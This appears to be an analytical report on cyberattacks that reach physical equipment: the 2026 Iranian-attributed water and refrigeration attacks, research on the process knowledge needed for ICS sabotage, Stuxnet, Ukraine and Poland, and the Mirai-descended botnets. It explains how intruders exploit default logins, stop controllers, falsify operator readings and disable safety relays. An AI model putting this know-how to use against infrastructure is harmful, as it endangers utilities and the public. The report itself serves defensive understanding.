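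In November, French security agencies attributed the refrigeration attacks to Shahid Kaveh, an IRGC cyber unit that they said was the same group as CyberAv3ngers, according to The Standard's *France says Iran behind 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on fridges*. The agencies cited the servers behind the attacks, the pattern of intrusion and traces of Farsi. On 30 November, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that CyberAv3ngers had spent 18 months preparing to tamper with several makes of controller. Its targets included American water utilities, according to ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026).

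Iran is therefore the likely source of the July attacks. But much of this evidence concerns the group's wider activity, and in July Minnesota's investigators had not established that one actor was behind every incident in the state.

### The cases compared

| Case | Way in | Physical effect | People or sites affected | Duration | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliquippa, November 2023 | Exposed controller, probably with a default password | Pumping at one station stopped | Station serves two towns | Not published | Manual backup |
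| Braham, July 2026 | Remote access to plant controls | Well and treatment plant stopped | About 1,700 residents; none lost water | 90 minutes to a couple of hours | Water tower, restored backup |
| South St. Paul, July 2026 | Not published | Some automatic controls disrupted | No loss of service | Not published | Manual operation |
| Clayton County, summer 2026 | Not published | Pump station stopped, pressure fell | Parts of the north of the county | Described as temporary | Service restored, water tested |
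| French food sites, October 2026 | Poorly protected refrigeration controls | Heat of up to 50°C, at least 15 fires | About 700 sites | About six hours | Spoiled stock discarded |

The water attacks mostly caused short disruptions at single sites, but CISA found that intruders were targeting water organisations of every size. The French victims included large chains, although each refrigeration system served only one site. One intruder can cause a large total loss by repeating a small attack hundreds of times.

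### Working by hand

CSIS credits manual control and stored water with preventing severe flooding or contamination in the water attacks. A pump motor can often run from a switch at its own panel, so a worker who reaches the station may be able to start it while the controller is still locked.

This fallback needs workers, and automation has reduced staffing. The superintendent of the water treatment plant in Concord, New Hampshire, told the New Hampshire Bulletin that the plant runs with less than half the staff it would need to operate offline. A town in that position could probably manage for a day or two with overtime. Several weeks would be much harder, especially if neighbouring towns had the same problem and couldn't lend workers.

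The FBI and EPA advise utilities to practise manual operation and to test their backups, their standby systems and their ability to keep a plant running while cut off from outside networks ("islanding"). They also recommend leaving the controller's mode switch in the "run" position, which blocks changes to the program. Engineers should check a backup before restoring it, because the intruders may have altered it too.

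Some operators avoid the problem by never installing remote control. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he had chosen not to install it in his wastewater system because keeping it updated and secure would take too much time and money.

Manual control did little to help the French shops, because much of the food had already spoiled by the time staff arrived and could switch off the equipment.

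### Did the attackers hold back?

Small Wars Journal gives two possible explanations for the limited damage in the United States. Iran may have wanted to show what it could do, as a deterrent, without using its full capability, or the attacks may have been close to the most it could manage.

There is some evidence that the intruders held back. In the campaign that US agencies described on 22 July, intruders altered program files, falsified the readings on operators' screens and disabled shutdown and alarm logic. People who could do that could have done more to some of the water systems than change a password. According to CSIS, CyberAv3ngers also presented the attacks as a warning to the United States to back down.

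But Iranian attackers have not always been restrained. CSIS lists a 2020 attempt to poison Israeli water by raising its chlorine levels. SecureWorld cites a news report of a Minnesota police memo, which said the July intruders had hoped to contaminate drinking water by lowering the pressure in the pipes. That claim is third-hand, so it deserves little weight by itself.

The French attack is better evidence. The damage was much greater in France than in the United States, even though Iran was fighting the United States and not France. Iran may have feared American retaliation more than French, so the attackers may still have held back in the United States. But a group willing to set refrigerators on fire in France probably didn't spare American pumps out of general caution.

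The equipment at each site explains more of the difference in damage than the attackers' intentions do. The same tampering stopped a plant in Braham but caused only communication faults in Plymouth. To choose how much damage to cause, the attackers would have needed to know what each controller did, and no published evidence shows that they knew this. Changing a controller's address may also have cut off the intruders' own access, which makes sense if they wanted quick disruption at many sites rather than precise control of a few.

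So the attackers probably used a method that worked on many controllers, and the layout of each plant determined the result. Attacks on this equipment could still do more damage. Clayton County lost pressure, and somebody rewrote control programs at several sites. NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems* cites a Wall Street Journal report in which American and Israeli officials say Iran is turning to more damaging methods, including control of industrial equipment.

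### Attacks that nobody announced

The public cases overrepresent attacks that the public notices. A town has to explain why it is asking residents to save water, but a factory can keep quiet about losing a pump for an hour. John Boisvert, who heads a New Hampshire water company, told the New Hampshire Bulletin that there had probably been more attacks that "we just don't know about".

Robert Lee, head of the industrial security company Dragos, told McLaughlin that he knew of victims outside the water sector. CSIS lists intrusions into fuel storage tanks at American petrol stations earlier in the war, but does not mention any physical effects.

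Minor cases are probably the most underreported, since a fire or a water outage is hard to hide. Counting every minor case would make the average attack look less harmful. But some serious cases also lack the details needed for comparison. In July 2026 a cyberattack put a British power station out of action for four days, according to an NBC report relayed in Newsbomb's *Ιρανικές κυβερνοεπιθέσεις κατά κρίσιμων υποδομών των ΗΠΑ*. A Western official said Iran was the suspect, but the report gives no details of how the attackers got in, so the case may not have involved an exposed controller.

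## Why is it hard to turn access to a controller into serious damage?

An intruder who can write to a controller can usually stop it and the equipment it runs. Causing a specific kind of damage, such as wrecking a machine or quietly spoiling a product, is much harder. The intruder has to know which signals matter, hold the process in a harmful state until the damage occurs, and prevent staff and safety equipment from interrupting it.

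### A heated tank

In a hypothetical food factory, a closed tank supplies hot water for cleaning. The tank can hold 10,000 litres and normally contains 6,000, at 60 degrees. A controller reads the level and temperature, opens and closes an inlet valve, and switches a heater on and off. A spring holds a relief valve shut until the pressure in the tank gets too high. An operator watches the readings on a screen and can close the inlet pipe by hand.

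An intruder who doesn't understand how the tank works can still interrupt the controller's cycle of reading sensors and setting outputs. On many controllers the outputs then switch off, so the heater goes cold and the factory has to stop cleaning.

Choosing a different outcome is harder, because the controller's memory consists largely of numbered entries called registers. Suppose three of them contain 612, 1 and 900. The operator's screen shows these as a temperature of 61.2 degrees, an open inlet valve and an alarm limit of 90% full. An outsider who sees only the numbers could just as easily read 612 as a level of 61.2%.

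Changing a register and watching what happens doesn't reliably show what its number represents either. If the 612 is a sensor reading, the controller replaces the false value in its next cycle. If it is a set point, the tank starts to respond, but minutes may pass before any other value changes noticeably. If it is an alarm limit, the change has no visible effect until the tank overfills.

Water also takes time to move and to heat. At 100 litres a minute, an inlet valve stuck open would take 40 minutes to fill the tank's remaining 4,000 litres. The 90% alarm would sound after 30 minutes, leaving the operator 10 more to close the pipe. A 200-kilowatt heater would take nearly an hour and a half to bring the normal contents to boiling point. Other processes are much faster. An electrical breaker, for example, opens in a fraction of a second, so staff can only reverse the change afterwards.

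If the operator misses the alarm, the relief valve still opens. It has no program or network link, so no message can hold it shut. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, a study of the Stuxnet worm, distinguishes production systems from protection systems, which act only when abnormal conditions threaten to destroy equipment or endanger people. Many larger plants also have safety controllers, separate computers that shut the process down when a reading passes a limit. With either protection, the attack probably cuts off the factory's hot water without destroying the tank.

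### How much does an intruder have to know?

In *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks*, Green, Krotofil and Abbasi (2017) studied how much process knowledge a simple attack requires. They built a small water plant from real industrial equipment and tried to flood one tank by pumping water into it from another.

The attackers had to find the entries for the right pump and valve, and to learn that the program allowed the transfer only in manual mode. To hide the flood, they also had to feed false readings to the local operator's screen. A second sensor measuring the level in the first tank reported to a remote control room through a different device, which they had to deal with separately. Hiding an attack matters more in a plant than in an office network, because an intruder can't erase physical evidence, such as a wet floor, the way they can erase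 a log file.

The copy of the controller's program on an engineer's laptop had titles and comments that showed which valve each step operated, but the copy inside the controller could consist of bare addresses. The researchers found these extremely difficult to interpret without other information. Operator screens, stored readings, network traffic and piping drawings each filled some of the gaps, but none filled them all. The drawings also showed one-way valves that stopped water from flowing in certain directions. Mechanical parts like these often don't appear in the control program, so an intruder who studied only the program could plan a physically impossible attack.

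Green and colleagues conclude that an attacker without detailed knowledge is unlikely to cause more than immediately obvious disruption. Their experiment only partly supports this. They attacked a plant they had built themselves, so the experiment shows what an outsider must learn but not how long the learning takes. It also includes a small counterexample, because their controller had only one active analogue sensor and the water level could be identified as the one input that kept changing. The protection from unlabelled registers grows with the number of signals, from little at a pumping station with one pump and one sensor to a lot at a refinery with thousands of signals.

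Later work tried to shorten the search. *PCaaD* (2021), short for "process comprehension at a distance", sets the goal of learning a whole process from its PLCs alone, without disturbing them. It starts from library functions, ready-made pieces of code that engineers reuse. For example, an outsider who recognises a standard function for holding a level steady can guess what the entries connected to it mean. The paper calls complete comprehension by this route a "holy grail" and presents its method as a step towards it.

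Chemical plants add another difficulty, because changing one part of the process affects the others. *What You Always Wanted and Now Can* (Krotofil and Larsen, 2015) argues that attackers who can't steer the process towards the result they want can do only limited damage, however good their access. *Rocking the pocket book* (Krotofil, Isakov and colleagues, 2015) sorts the possible damage into harm to equipment, harm to production and breaches of regulations. It uses a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of glues and paints. Hack in the Box's summary of the conference talk, also titled *Rocking the Pocket Book*, describes a complete attack on the simulated plant, designed to cause lasting economic loss without anyone suspecting an intruder.

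An attacker can rerun a simulation as often as necessary, but may get only one chance at a real plant before staff notice. Spoiling a batch of chemicals is still a sensible goal. A process chemist writing in Chemical Facility Security News (2015) expects a catastrophic attack on a chemical plant to be much harder to carry out than one that spoils a batch, and worries more about the spoiled batch. Several kinds of attacker would have a motive to spoil one, and the company is less likely to detect the attack or report it.

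### The campaigns that reached physical equipment

| Campaign | Preparation | Knowledge used | Effect | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, about 2007–2010 | Years | Detailed design of one plant | Probably broke centrifuges; number uncertain | Attackers avoided sudden destruction |
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | Possibly six months or more | Company networks and operators' own software | About 225,000 customers without power for hours | Staff switched to manual control |
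| Ukrainian grid, 2016 | Probably months | Grid protocols, layout of one substation | Part of Kyiv without power for about an hour | Staff restored power; attack on relays failed |
| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | About a year | Workings of one type of safety controller | Plant shut down | Safety controllers failed safe |
| Ukrainian grid, 2022 | About four months | One substation's supervisory software | Power cut of unpublished size | Not published |
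| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | At least three weeks | Default logins on common equipment | At least 30 sites lost contact with grid operators | Sites kept generating |
| Large Polish heating plant, 2025 | Up to nine months | Office network and control-system documents | No reported loss of heat | Security software blocked the attack |
| Smaller Polish heating plant, 2025 | 11 days | Location of the main controllers | Turbine and water treatment stopped | Staff reloaded backups |

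Stuxnet relied on more process knowledge than any other attack in the table. Iran's uranium centrifuges broke often, so its engineers had built a protection system that isolated failing machines and released excess gas pressure. An early version of the worm took over this system and was designed to raise the pressure while showing the control room a 21-second loop of normal readings. Langner infers that the worm's makers knew the plant in extraordinary detail. He also thinks the attack was so specific to the plant that a small change in configuration would have defeated it, and Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each group.

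The version that followed in 2009 was simpler. It sped the rotors up from 63,000 revolutions a minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes, and about a month later slowed them almost to a stop before speeding them up again. It left the protection system alone, which Langner takes as a sign that the attackers wanted to wear the machines out rather than destroy them all at once. How well this worked is still uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet take out 1000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant* finds that more centrifuges broke than expected and that Stuxnet could have been the cause. Langner points out that nobody knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected.

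The attackers who caused the December 2015 blackout in Ukraine needed to know much less physics. According to E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), they stole staff logins and disconnected substations through the control software that operators normally used. They hit three electricity companies within 30 minutes. Software built for operators shows breakers by name, so its users don't have to work out which register controls which breaker.

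The intruders in the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid spent most of their time learning the companies' networks and coordinating the attack. E-ISAC and SANS consider this long reconnaissance the intruders' greatest strength, ahead of any tool they used. The intruders also ruined communication devices at substations and flooded one company's call centre with calls. Even so, workers restored power within hours by going to the substations and operating them manually, according to CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*.

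A year later, malware known as Industroyer or CrashOverride opened breakers at a substation near Kyiv. The malware, analysed in E-ISAC and SANS's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017), could send grid commands by itself. Joe Slowik of the security company Dragos later argued that the attackers had also meant to disable protective relays so that restoring the power would cause lasting damage. These relays disconnect equipment when they detect a fault. A programming error apparently prevented the attackers from disabling them. In October 2022, intruders again cut power from a Ukrainian substation, this time through its supervisory software. Mandiant, the security company that investigated, did not publish the size of the outage.

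In 2017, the Triton attackers reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant and tried to reprogram them. Some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, which led the owner to investigate. According to the security company FireEye, the attackers had spent almost a year in the owner's networks before they reached the computer that programs the safety system. If their code had worked, they might have removed the plant's last automatic protection, but they would still have needed a second attack to make the process dangerous.

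### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, attackers hit several kinds of target in Poland's energy sector. At the wind and solar farms, they damaged the controllers that link each site to its grid operator. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national response team, found that the farms kept generating. The attackers' access could have allowed them to interrupt generation, but the team calculates that even losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid.

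Suspicious activity at a heating plant serving nearly half a million customers began between March and May. Intruders copied login databases and searched systems with "scada" in their names, then tried to erase the organisation's computers. The wiping program started on more than 100 machines before security software detected it changing bait files and stopped it. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the spring and autumn intruders were the same.

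CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes another attack that morning, at a smaller plant that heats homes for about 50,000 people. The intruders came in through a wind farm and a private mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with remote sites. On that network they found one of the plant's controllers, which still had its factory password. They scanned the plant's own network, then connected to three of its main controllers on Christmas Day. Four days later they stopped and locked those three controllers, and a steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down.

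Staff began recovery at about 7.30, half an hour after the disruption, while the intruders were still connected. The staff reset the controllers and loaded backups of the programs, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The intruders also failed to reach some of the motor drives. CERT Polska thinks this was because they hadn't finished their reconnaissance. The plant first blamed the stoppage on maintenance contractors, so a crude attack can pass for an ordinary fault even when nobody disguises it.

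Official accounts of the danger differ. The Record quotes a Polish minister who said the attacks came "very close" to a blackout for almost 500,000 people, while *EU-UK sanctions target Russia over Europe-wide 'vast cyber campaign'* (Ormiston, 2026) describes a threat to the heating of up to half a million consumers. CERT Polska's findings about the grid make the loss of heating the more plausible danger. But the intruders at the large plant were erasing data, and the published findings don't show that they had control of its boilers or turbines.

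In July 2026, Britain and the European Union blamed Center 16 of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) for the attack on Poland's grid, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. CERT Polska did not attribute the attack on the smaller plant. If a state service was behind all of the attacks, a shortage of skilled staff is unlikely to explain their limited effects. Lack of time, or a preference for quick and visible disruption, is a more likely explanation.

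### Which objections hold up?

One objection to this section's argument is that an intruder may not need to understand the process. Shutting down a plant in winter is harmful enough, and the smaller Polish plant was shut down only 11 days after the first recorded scan. *Identifying Near-Optimal Single-Shot Attacks on ICSs with Limited Process Knowledge* (2022) found that an attacker with only an outline of how information flows through a plant could choose manipulations that shut it down on the first attempt.

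*Dead Man's PLC* (2023) proposes a form of extortion that also needs only minimal process knowledge. The attacker adds code that runs alongside the plant's normal program and disrupts the process if anyone tampers with the code or a deadline passes. This is a serious problem for defenders because their usual response, restoring the controller, could trigger the disruption. But it is a research proposal, and none of the cases in the table involved anything like it.

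Attackers can also get around this problem when many sites use the same equipment. The Polish farms used the same few makes of device, often with default logins, and the intruders worked through them in order of network address, at least partly automatically. French refrigeration controllers offered a similar opportunity in 2026, but unlike the Polish devices, their function was easy to guess. The method failed on some Polish operator computers because their administrator password was different. Green and colleagues accept that a simple attack can spread across sites with the same device, but argue that attackers would have to study two waterworks of different size and age separately before they could manipulate them precisely.

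Intruders can find the missing knowledge in public sources or steal it. In Ukraine, suppliers had published lists of the equipment they had installed. In Poland, intruders downloaded files and emails about control systems and network upgrades, but the attack they then launched hardly used them. Either they never finished studying the documents or they wanted them for later. The theft of plant documents is well established, but only Stuxnet shows what someone can do with a nearly complete set.

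Attackers can also reach safety systems. Stuxnet took one over, Triton reached another, and in two of the Polish cases intruders disabled protective relays through a built-in account with a default password. None of these attacks is known to have caused a catastrophe. Disabling protection only removes a barrier, and something else must then go wrong, either by accident or because the attacker causes it. Because attackers can reach it, a safety function on a networked computer is weaker protection than a spring-loaded valve, but it still adds work for them.

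The cases best support the point about crude disruption, which spreads because many sites use the same equipment. They don't show that precise, lasting damage has become easy. The French fires are the main warning against relying on that difficulty, because simple equipment in an empty shop made a fire possible without a sophisticated plan.

### If process knowledge became cheap

Langner wrote in 2013 that the method behind Stuxnet could be taught in school and eventually turned into algorithms. He also argued that attackers could copy its tactics without the resources of a state. Tools that interpret compiled controller programs, such as *PLC-BinX* (2026), could do part of this work, for defenders as well as intruders. AI agents might do more of it by matching drawings, screens and network traffic, but their reliability would have to be tested.

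Attackers in physical sabotage campaigns already seem to use language models for ordinary programming. On the same day as the energy attacks, intruders tried to erase files at a Polish manufacturing company, and CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote the function that overwrote them. The function was slower than overwriting each file completely, so it isn't evidence of skill, and writing it required no understanding of how a plant works.

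If learning how each plant's process works took less effort, an intruder with access to 100 water systems could pick out the pumps whose failure would matter, instead of changing passwords on every system and letting the result depend on each plant's layout. Slow damage, such as a machine that wears out early or a product that keeps failing inspection, would become practical against companies too small to justify months of reconnaissance today. Keeping drawings secret, which Green and colleagues recommend, would help less if software could reconstruct the same information from the controller.

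The tank would still take 40 minutes to fill, but that helps only if the operator knows the level is rising. A better-informed intruder would falsify the reading on the screen and silence the alarm. The factory would then depend on a gauge read at the tank, a hand valve on the inlet pipe and a spring-loaded relief valve.

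## What did the Mirai botnet show about household devices?

Mirai, a malicious program that appeared in August 2016, took over hundreds of thousands of security cameras, video recorders and home routers. The devices formed a botnet that carried out distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines at once send a website or network more traffic than it can handle. Unlike Stuxnet's makers, who had to know one plant in detail, Mirai's makers needed to know very little about each device because they used it only to send traffic.

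Mirai's makers wanted money. According to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* (2026), they ran a company that sold DDoS protection to people who hosted servers for the game Minecraft, and they attacked such servers to attract customers. They published Mirai's code in the autumn of 2016, and other people have been building botnets from it ever since.

### How Mirai spread

Each infected device sent short messages to random internet addresses, looking for Telnet, an old service for logging in to a computer remotely. When a device answered, Mirai tried ten username and password pairs picked at random from a list of 62, many of them factory defaults. If one pair worked, Mirai reported it to a server along with the device's address. A separate program then logged in, identified the device's system and installed a matching version of the malware. The newly infected device searched for others to infect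 while it waited for attack commands.

In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues reconstructed the outbreak almost minute by minute. On 1 August, a single address at an American hosting company scanned the internet for about two hours. The botnet appeared about 40 minutes later. In its first minute, 834 devices were scanning. Mirai had infected about 11,000 devices after ten minutes and 64,500 after 20 hours.

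Mirai infections doubled about every 75 minutes at first. Earlier worms that attacked ordinary computers spread faster, with Code Red doubling every 37 minutes and Blaster every 9. The researchers suggest that Mirai was slower because its victims had slow processors and connections, because guessing passwords from a short list often failed, or because the server installing the malware couldn't keep up.

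### How many devices did it control?

The researchers mainly used a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million internet addresses that receives traffic but never replies. Because Mirai chose addresses at random, more than one in a thousand of its probes landed there. The probes were easy to recognise because Mirai copied the destination address into a field that normally holds a random number. About 86 probes in the whole data set would be expected to match this pattern by chance, but the telescope recorded 116.2 billion.

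Mirai's scans came from 55.4 million addresses, far more than the number of infected devices. Temporary addresses inflate such totals because a device can be counted again each time its address changes, and the same problem affects counts of industrial controllers. Antonakakis and colleagues therefore counted only the addresses that were scanning at the start of each hour, because most addresses don't change in so short a time. This method can undercount, because it misses devices that have paused their scanning and counts several devices behind one home router as one.

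The hourly count of devices infected with Mirai held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 in September 2016. It peaked at about 600,000 at the end of November, after a new version of Mirai began exploiting a flaw in the service that internet providers use to manage home routers. By late February 2017, the count had fallen to about 100,000.

Address changes still complicate such counts. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, analysed a newer botnet in the autumn of 2025. Its analysis, *Aisuru botnet*, found that 74% of the attacking addresses were active for two days or less.

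### What were the infected devices?

To identify the infected devices, the researchers looked up their addresses in Censys' scans. They kept only replies recorded within 20 minutes of Mirai activity, when the address probably still belonged to the infected device. Only 31.5% of the remaining 1.8 million replies revealed a device's type, model or maker.

The mix of device types depended on which service had replied. Among replies from encrypted web pages, 37% came from cameras or recorders and 56% from devices of unknown type. Among replies from file-transfer services, half came from routers and nearly all the rest from devices of unknown type. For two other services, the device type was unknown in more than 95% of replies.

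Cameras, recorders and routers were the most common devices among the Mirai infections that Antonakakis and colleagues could identify. They conclude that these devices made up the majority of all infections, which is more than their data show. But the unidentified devices were probably also small and cheap, because most infected devices scanned at less than 250 bytes per second, far more slowly than the computers that earlier worms had infected, and the passwords in Mirai's versions were mostly associated with the same kinds of household and office equipment.

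### Computers that happened to be cameras

The internet company Akamai ran a program that posed as an infected device and recorded the commands sent by the botnet's operators. Between September 2016 and February 2017 it collected 64,000 commands, which came to 15,194 attacks after the researchers merged repeats. Each command specified a target, a method and a duration. The same command worked on cameras and printers, and an operator didn't need to know what a camera was pointed at.

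Mirai could grow so large because sending traffic requires only a processor and a connection, which every networked device has. One simple program could therefore use equipment from dozens of manufacturers. Turning that equipment on and off would have required different instructions for different models.

Any physical control Mirai gained was a side effect of logging in to devices. The login usually gave it control of the device's whole computer, including any attached motor or relay, but routers and recorders move nothing outside their own cases, and a camera can at most turn its lens. The peak of 600,000 infected devices is therefore poor evidence of how many door locks or heaters an intruder could operate at once, or of whether a botnet of high-power appliances could disturb an electricity grid.

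On 21 September 2016, the Mirai botnet flooded the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers cybercrime, with 623 gigabits of traffic per second. If 200,000 devices took part, each needed to send an average of only about 3 megabits per second, which many home connections could manage.

A month later, attacks on Dyn, a company that translated website names into internet addresses, made Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter hard to reach. The attackers were probably aiming at Sony's PlayStation network rather than those sites. The addresses they targeted at Dyn all served that network, and the same botnet attacked other gaming services that day.

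Such floods can affect physical equipment indirectly. A thermostat that gets its settings from the maker's cloud can't receive new ones while the cloud is unreachable, although it will keep heating to the last setting it received. Of the Mirai attacks that specified a port, about 185 (roughly 3%) targeted a port often used for the industrial protocol DNP3. The port number doesn't prove that the target was industrial equipment, and the study doesn't report any effect on a plant.

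### Restarting a camera, and destroying one

After installing itself, Mirai deleted its own file and ran only in the device's working memory. Unplugging a camera and plugging it back in therefore removed the infection but did not change the camera's password.

The telescope's figures can be used to estimate how long a vulnerable camera would stay uninfected. Over seven months, each listening address received about 25,000 Mirai probes, or one every 12 minutes on average. If each probe tried ten of 62 passwords, a camera using one of the 62 had roughly a one-in-six chance of infection per probe, so it would typically be infected within an hour or two. This estimate is rough because the rate of probing varied and some versions of Mirai looked for other services.

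BrickerBot, which appeared in 2017, corrupted devices' storage so that they no longer worked, even after a restart. It got in through weaknesses similar to those Mirai used, including passwords permanently built into the devices, according to ICS-CERT's *BrickerBot Permanent Denial-of-Service Attack (Update A)* (2017). *“BrickerBot” Results In Permanent Denial-of-Service*, from Radware, the security company that discovered the malware, reports 1,895 attempts on a single honeypot in four days. When Radware tried the malware on a camera, even a factory reset didn't restore it.

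*BrickerBot Author Retires Claiming to Have Bricked over 10 Million IoTs*, reposted by Bangladesh's national response team (BGD e-GOV CIRT), reports that BrickerBot's anonymous author claimed to have disabled over 10 million devices in a project called "Internet Chemotherapy". He presented it as a way to keep the devices out of botnets like Mirai. His is the only figure for the total damage, and nobody has confirmed it. Attempts on a honeypot don't measure how many real devices failed.

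BrickerBot, which destroyed devices, did more harm to their owners than Mirai, whose victims often noticed nothing. But destroying a device ends the intruder's control of it, so a botnet operator who rents out devices has a reason to keep them working.

### Aisuru and Kimwolf reach behind the router

Aisuru, a botnet descended from Mirai, appeared in 2024. It infects much the same types of device as Mirai, but its operators keep finding new flaws in the devices' software as well as using passwords. Kimwolf, an offshoot first seen in October 2025, infects devices that run Android, mainly cheap television boxes. These devices usually sit behind a home router, so Mirai's random scanning couldn't have found them.

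The Kimwolf botnet reached household devices through residential proxy networks. These networks relay their customers' traffic through devices in ordinary homes, so the traffic appears to come from a household's address instead of the customer's. Nokia's *One year later* (2026) describes two ways a device joins. Its owner installs an app that contains the relay software, usually without being told about it, or buys a cheap streaming box with the software already installed. The router allows the connection to the proxy network because the device opens it from inside the home.

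In many of these proxy networks, a customer could direct the relay back at the device it was running on, where a service meant for software developers accepted commands without a password. Anyone who rented access to such a network could therefore take over its devices.

Nokia attributes much of the growth in residential proxies to AI companies, which use household internet addresses to collect training data from websites that try to block them. It estimates that the trade is worth $2 billion to $3 billion a year, up from less than $100 million five years earlier, and says customers pay up to $95 to rent one American household's internet address for two weeks. If Nokia is right, demand for training data helps fund the networks that botnets exploit, although fraudsters use the same addresses.

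Estimates of the botnets' size vary. Nokia puts Kimwolf at 1.8 million devices, while The Hacker News' *AISURU/Kimwolf Botnet Launches Record-Setting 31.4 Tbps DDoS Attack* (2026) gives more than 2 million. *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) estimated that Aisuru had between 1 and 4 million. Clubic's *Comment ces chercheurs tentent d'enrayer les botnets Kimwolf et Aisuru* (2026) reports that the network operator Lumen saw only about 200,000 devices a day contact Aisuru's servers in September 2025. A daily count is lower than a total over months, and each company sees only part of the internet.

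In November 2025 the two botnets sent 31.4 terabits per second to a target for 35 seconds, about 50 times the rate of the attack on Krebs. They had several times as many devices as Mirai, but faster home connections account for more of the difference. Nokia's network-security unit, Deepfield (2026), found that the average bandwidth of infected North American devices rose from 275 to 482 megabits per second in one year. At the higher speed, about 65,000 devices could produce an attack of that size.

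### The takedown of March 2026

On 19 March 2026, American authorities seized internet domains and servers that controlled the botnets Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, while Canadian and German police acted against the people running them. The four botnets had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man in May who was suspected of building and operating Kimwolf.

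Seizing the servers cuts devices off from their operator but doesn't repair the devices. Lumen had already blocked more than 550 of the two botnets' servers over four months, and each time the operators returned within hours. Nokia's *DDoS in 2025* reports that after an American takedown of another botnet in August 2025, other operators took over its devices within days.

The March operation had more lasting results. Nokia, which took part in it, says that Kimwolf is no longer active. More than 20 smaller botnets have replaced it and compete for the same devices, so the typical attack now uses 20,000 to 30,000 devices instead of hundreds of thousands. But Aisuru seems to have recovered. Only 9% of its known servers survived the takedown, yet within four months a public database listed more than twice as many as before the takedown. Censys acknowledges that part of the increase may come from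 closer attention, since volunteers supply the database.

Cloudflare's counts of the attacks it blocked in 2026 cover the periods before and after the takedown.

| Quarter of 2026 | Attacks that flood a network | Attacks above 1 terabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | 10.0 million | 130 |
| April–June | 13.2 million | 805 |
| July–September | 18.2 million | 251 |

The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026) says the takedown probably caused the third-quarter drop in very large attacks. The timing makes that doubtful. In the three months after the takedown, the number of such attacks rose sixfold, and Cloudflare (2026) found that traffic peaked in April. The third-quarter number was still nearly twice the first-quarter number. The takedown may have had a delayed effect, and the May arrest and a separate police action against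 DDoS-for-hire services may also have helped, but these counts can't separate the causes.

Mirai's own code is still in use. Cloudflare (2026) classed 57 petabytes of traffic in August alone as Mirai, about a fifth of all the flood traffic it blocked in the third quarter.

### Eight to nine million attacking devices?

Nokia also estimates that the number of devices taking part in DDoS attacks on a given day rose from about 1 million to between 8 and 9 million. If correct, that is around 15 times Mirai's peak. Nokia measured the rise over the year to June 2026, so much of it probably came before the March takedown, although Censys repeats the figure next to its account of the takedown, which makes it look as if the botnets grew eightfold afterwards.

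Some of the growth between the starting and finishing figures may reflect a broader definition. In an earlier presentation, Nokia Deepfield described the 1 million as covering an older type of botnet, and a later total of 5 million as covering that type plus residential proxies. Nokia calls its figures point-in-time estimates, and they come from its own data. It also sells protection against these attacks, so it has an interest in reporting a large number.

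A big increase is still plausible, because the Justice Department's figure for only four botnets is three million devices. Nokia Deepfield suggests an even larger increase by comparing about 1 million active devices in the older botnets with 100 to 200 million that the newer ones could exploit. That comparison exaggerates the change, because it compares infected devices with devices that could be infected.

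### Why old components stay in use

Botnets recover partly because manufacturers keep selling devices with old flaws. Censys gives the example of Boa, a small program that serves a device's settings page. Its developers abandoned it in 2005, but more than 500,000 hosts still ran it in July 2026, including over 82,000 with cameras.

Boa usually gets into a product through the kit of ready-made software that a chip maker supplies with its hardware. The device maker adds its own features and brand and may not know that the kit includes this old program, while the chip maker has little reason to revise a kit it has already delivered. About 19,900 of the hosts running Boa also presented a certificate from the chip maker Realtek, which fits this account but covers only 4% of them.

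Owners can't fix the flaw themselves, because a typical household device accepts its software only as one complete, digitally signed package, and only the manufacturer can replace any part of it. When the manufacturer stops issuing updates, the flaw is permanent. Nokia adds that some companies quietly switch off their update systems to save on support costs.

Nobody involved has much reason to pay for a repair. A camera that takes part in an attack usually still works, and the attack harms the website it targets, not the camera's owner. The owner may never know, and because most of these devices have no screen or registered user, researchers who find an infected one have no way to notify its owner.

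### Which remedies fit the evidence?

Since 29 April 2024, Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has required each consumer device to have its own password or let the user set one. This password rule would have blocked most of Mirai's early infections, which depended on one password opening thousands of devices. It would not have fixed the router flaw behind the November 2016 peak, or stopped Kimwolf, which needed no password.

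The British law also requires manufacturers to state how long they will provide security updates, but it sets no minimum period. It applies only to new sales, so a camera bought in 2023 can keep its factory password for as long as it runs.

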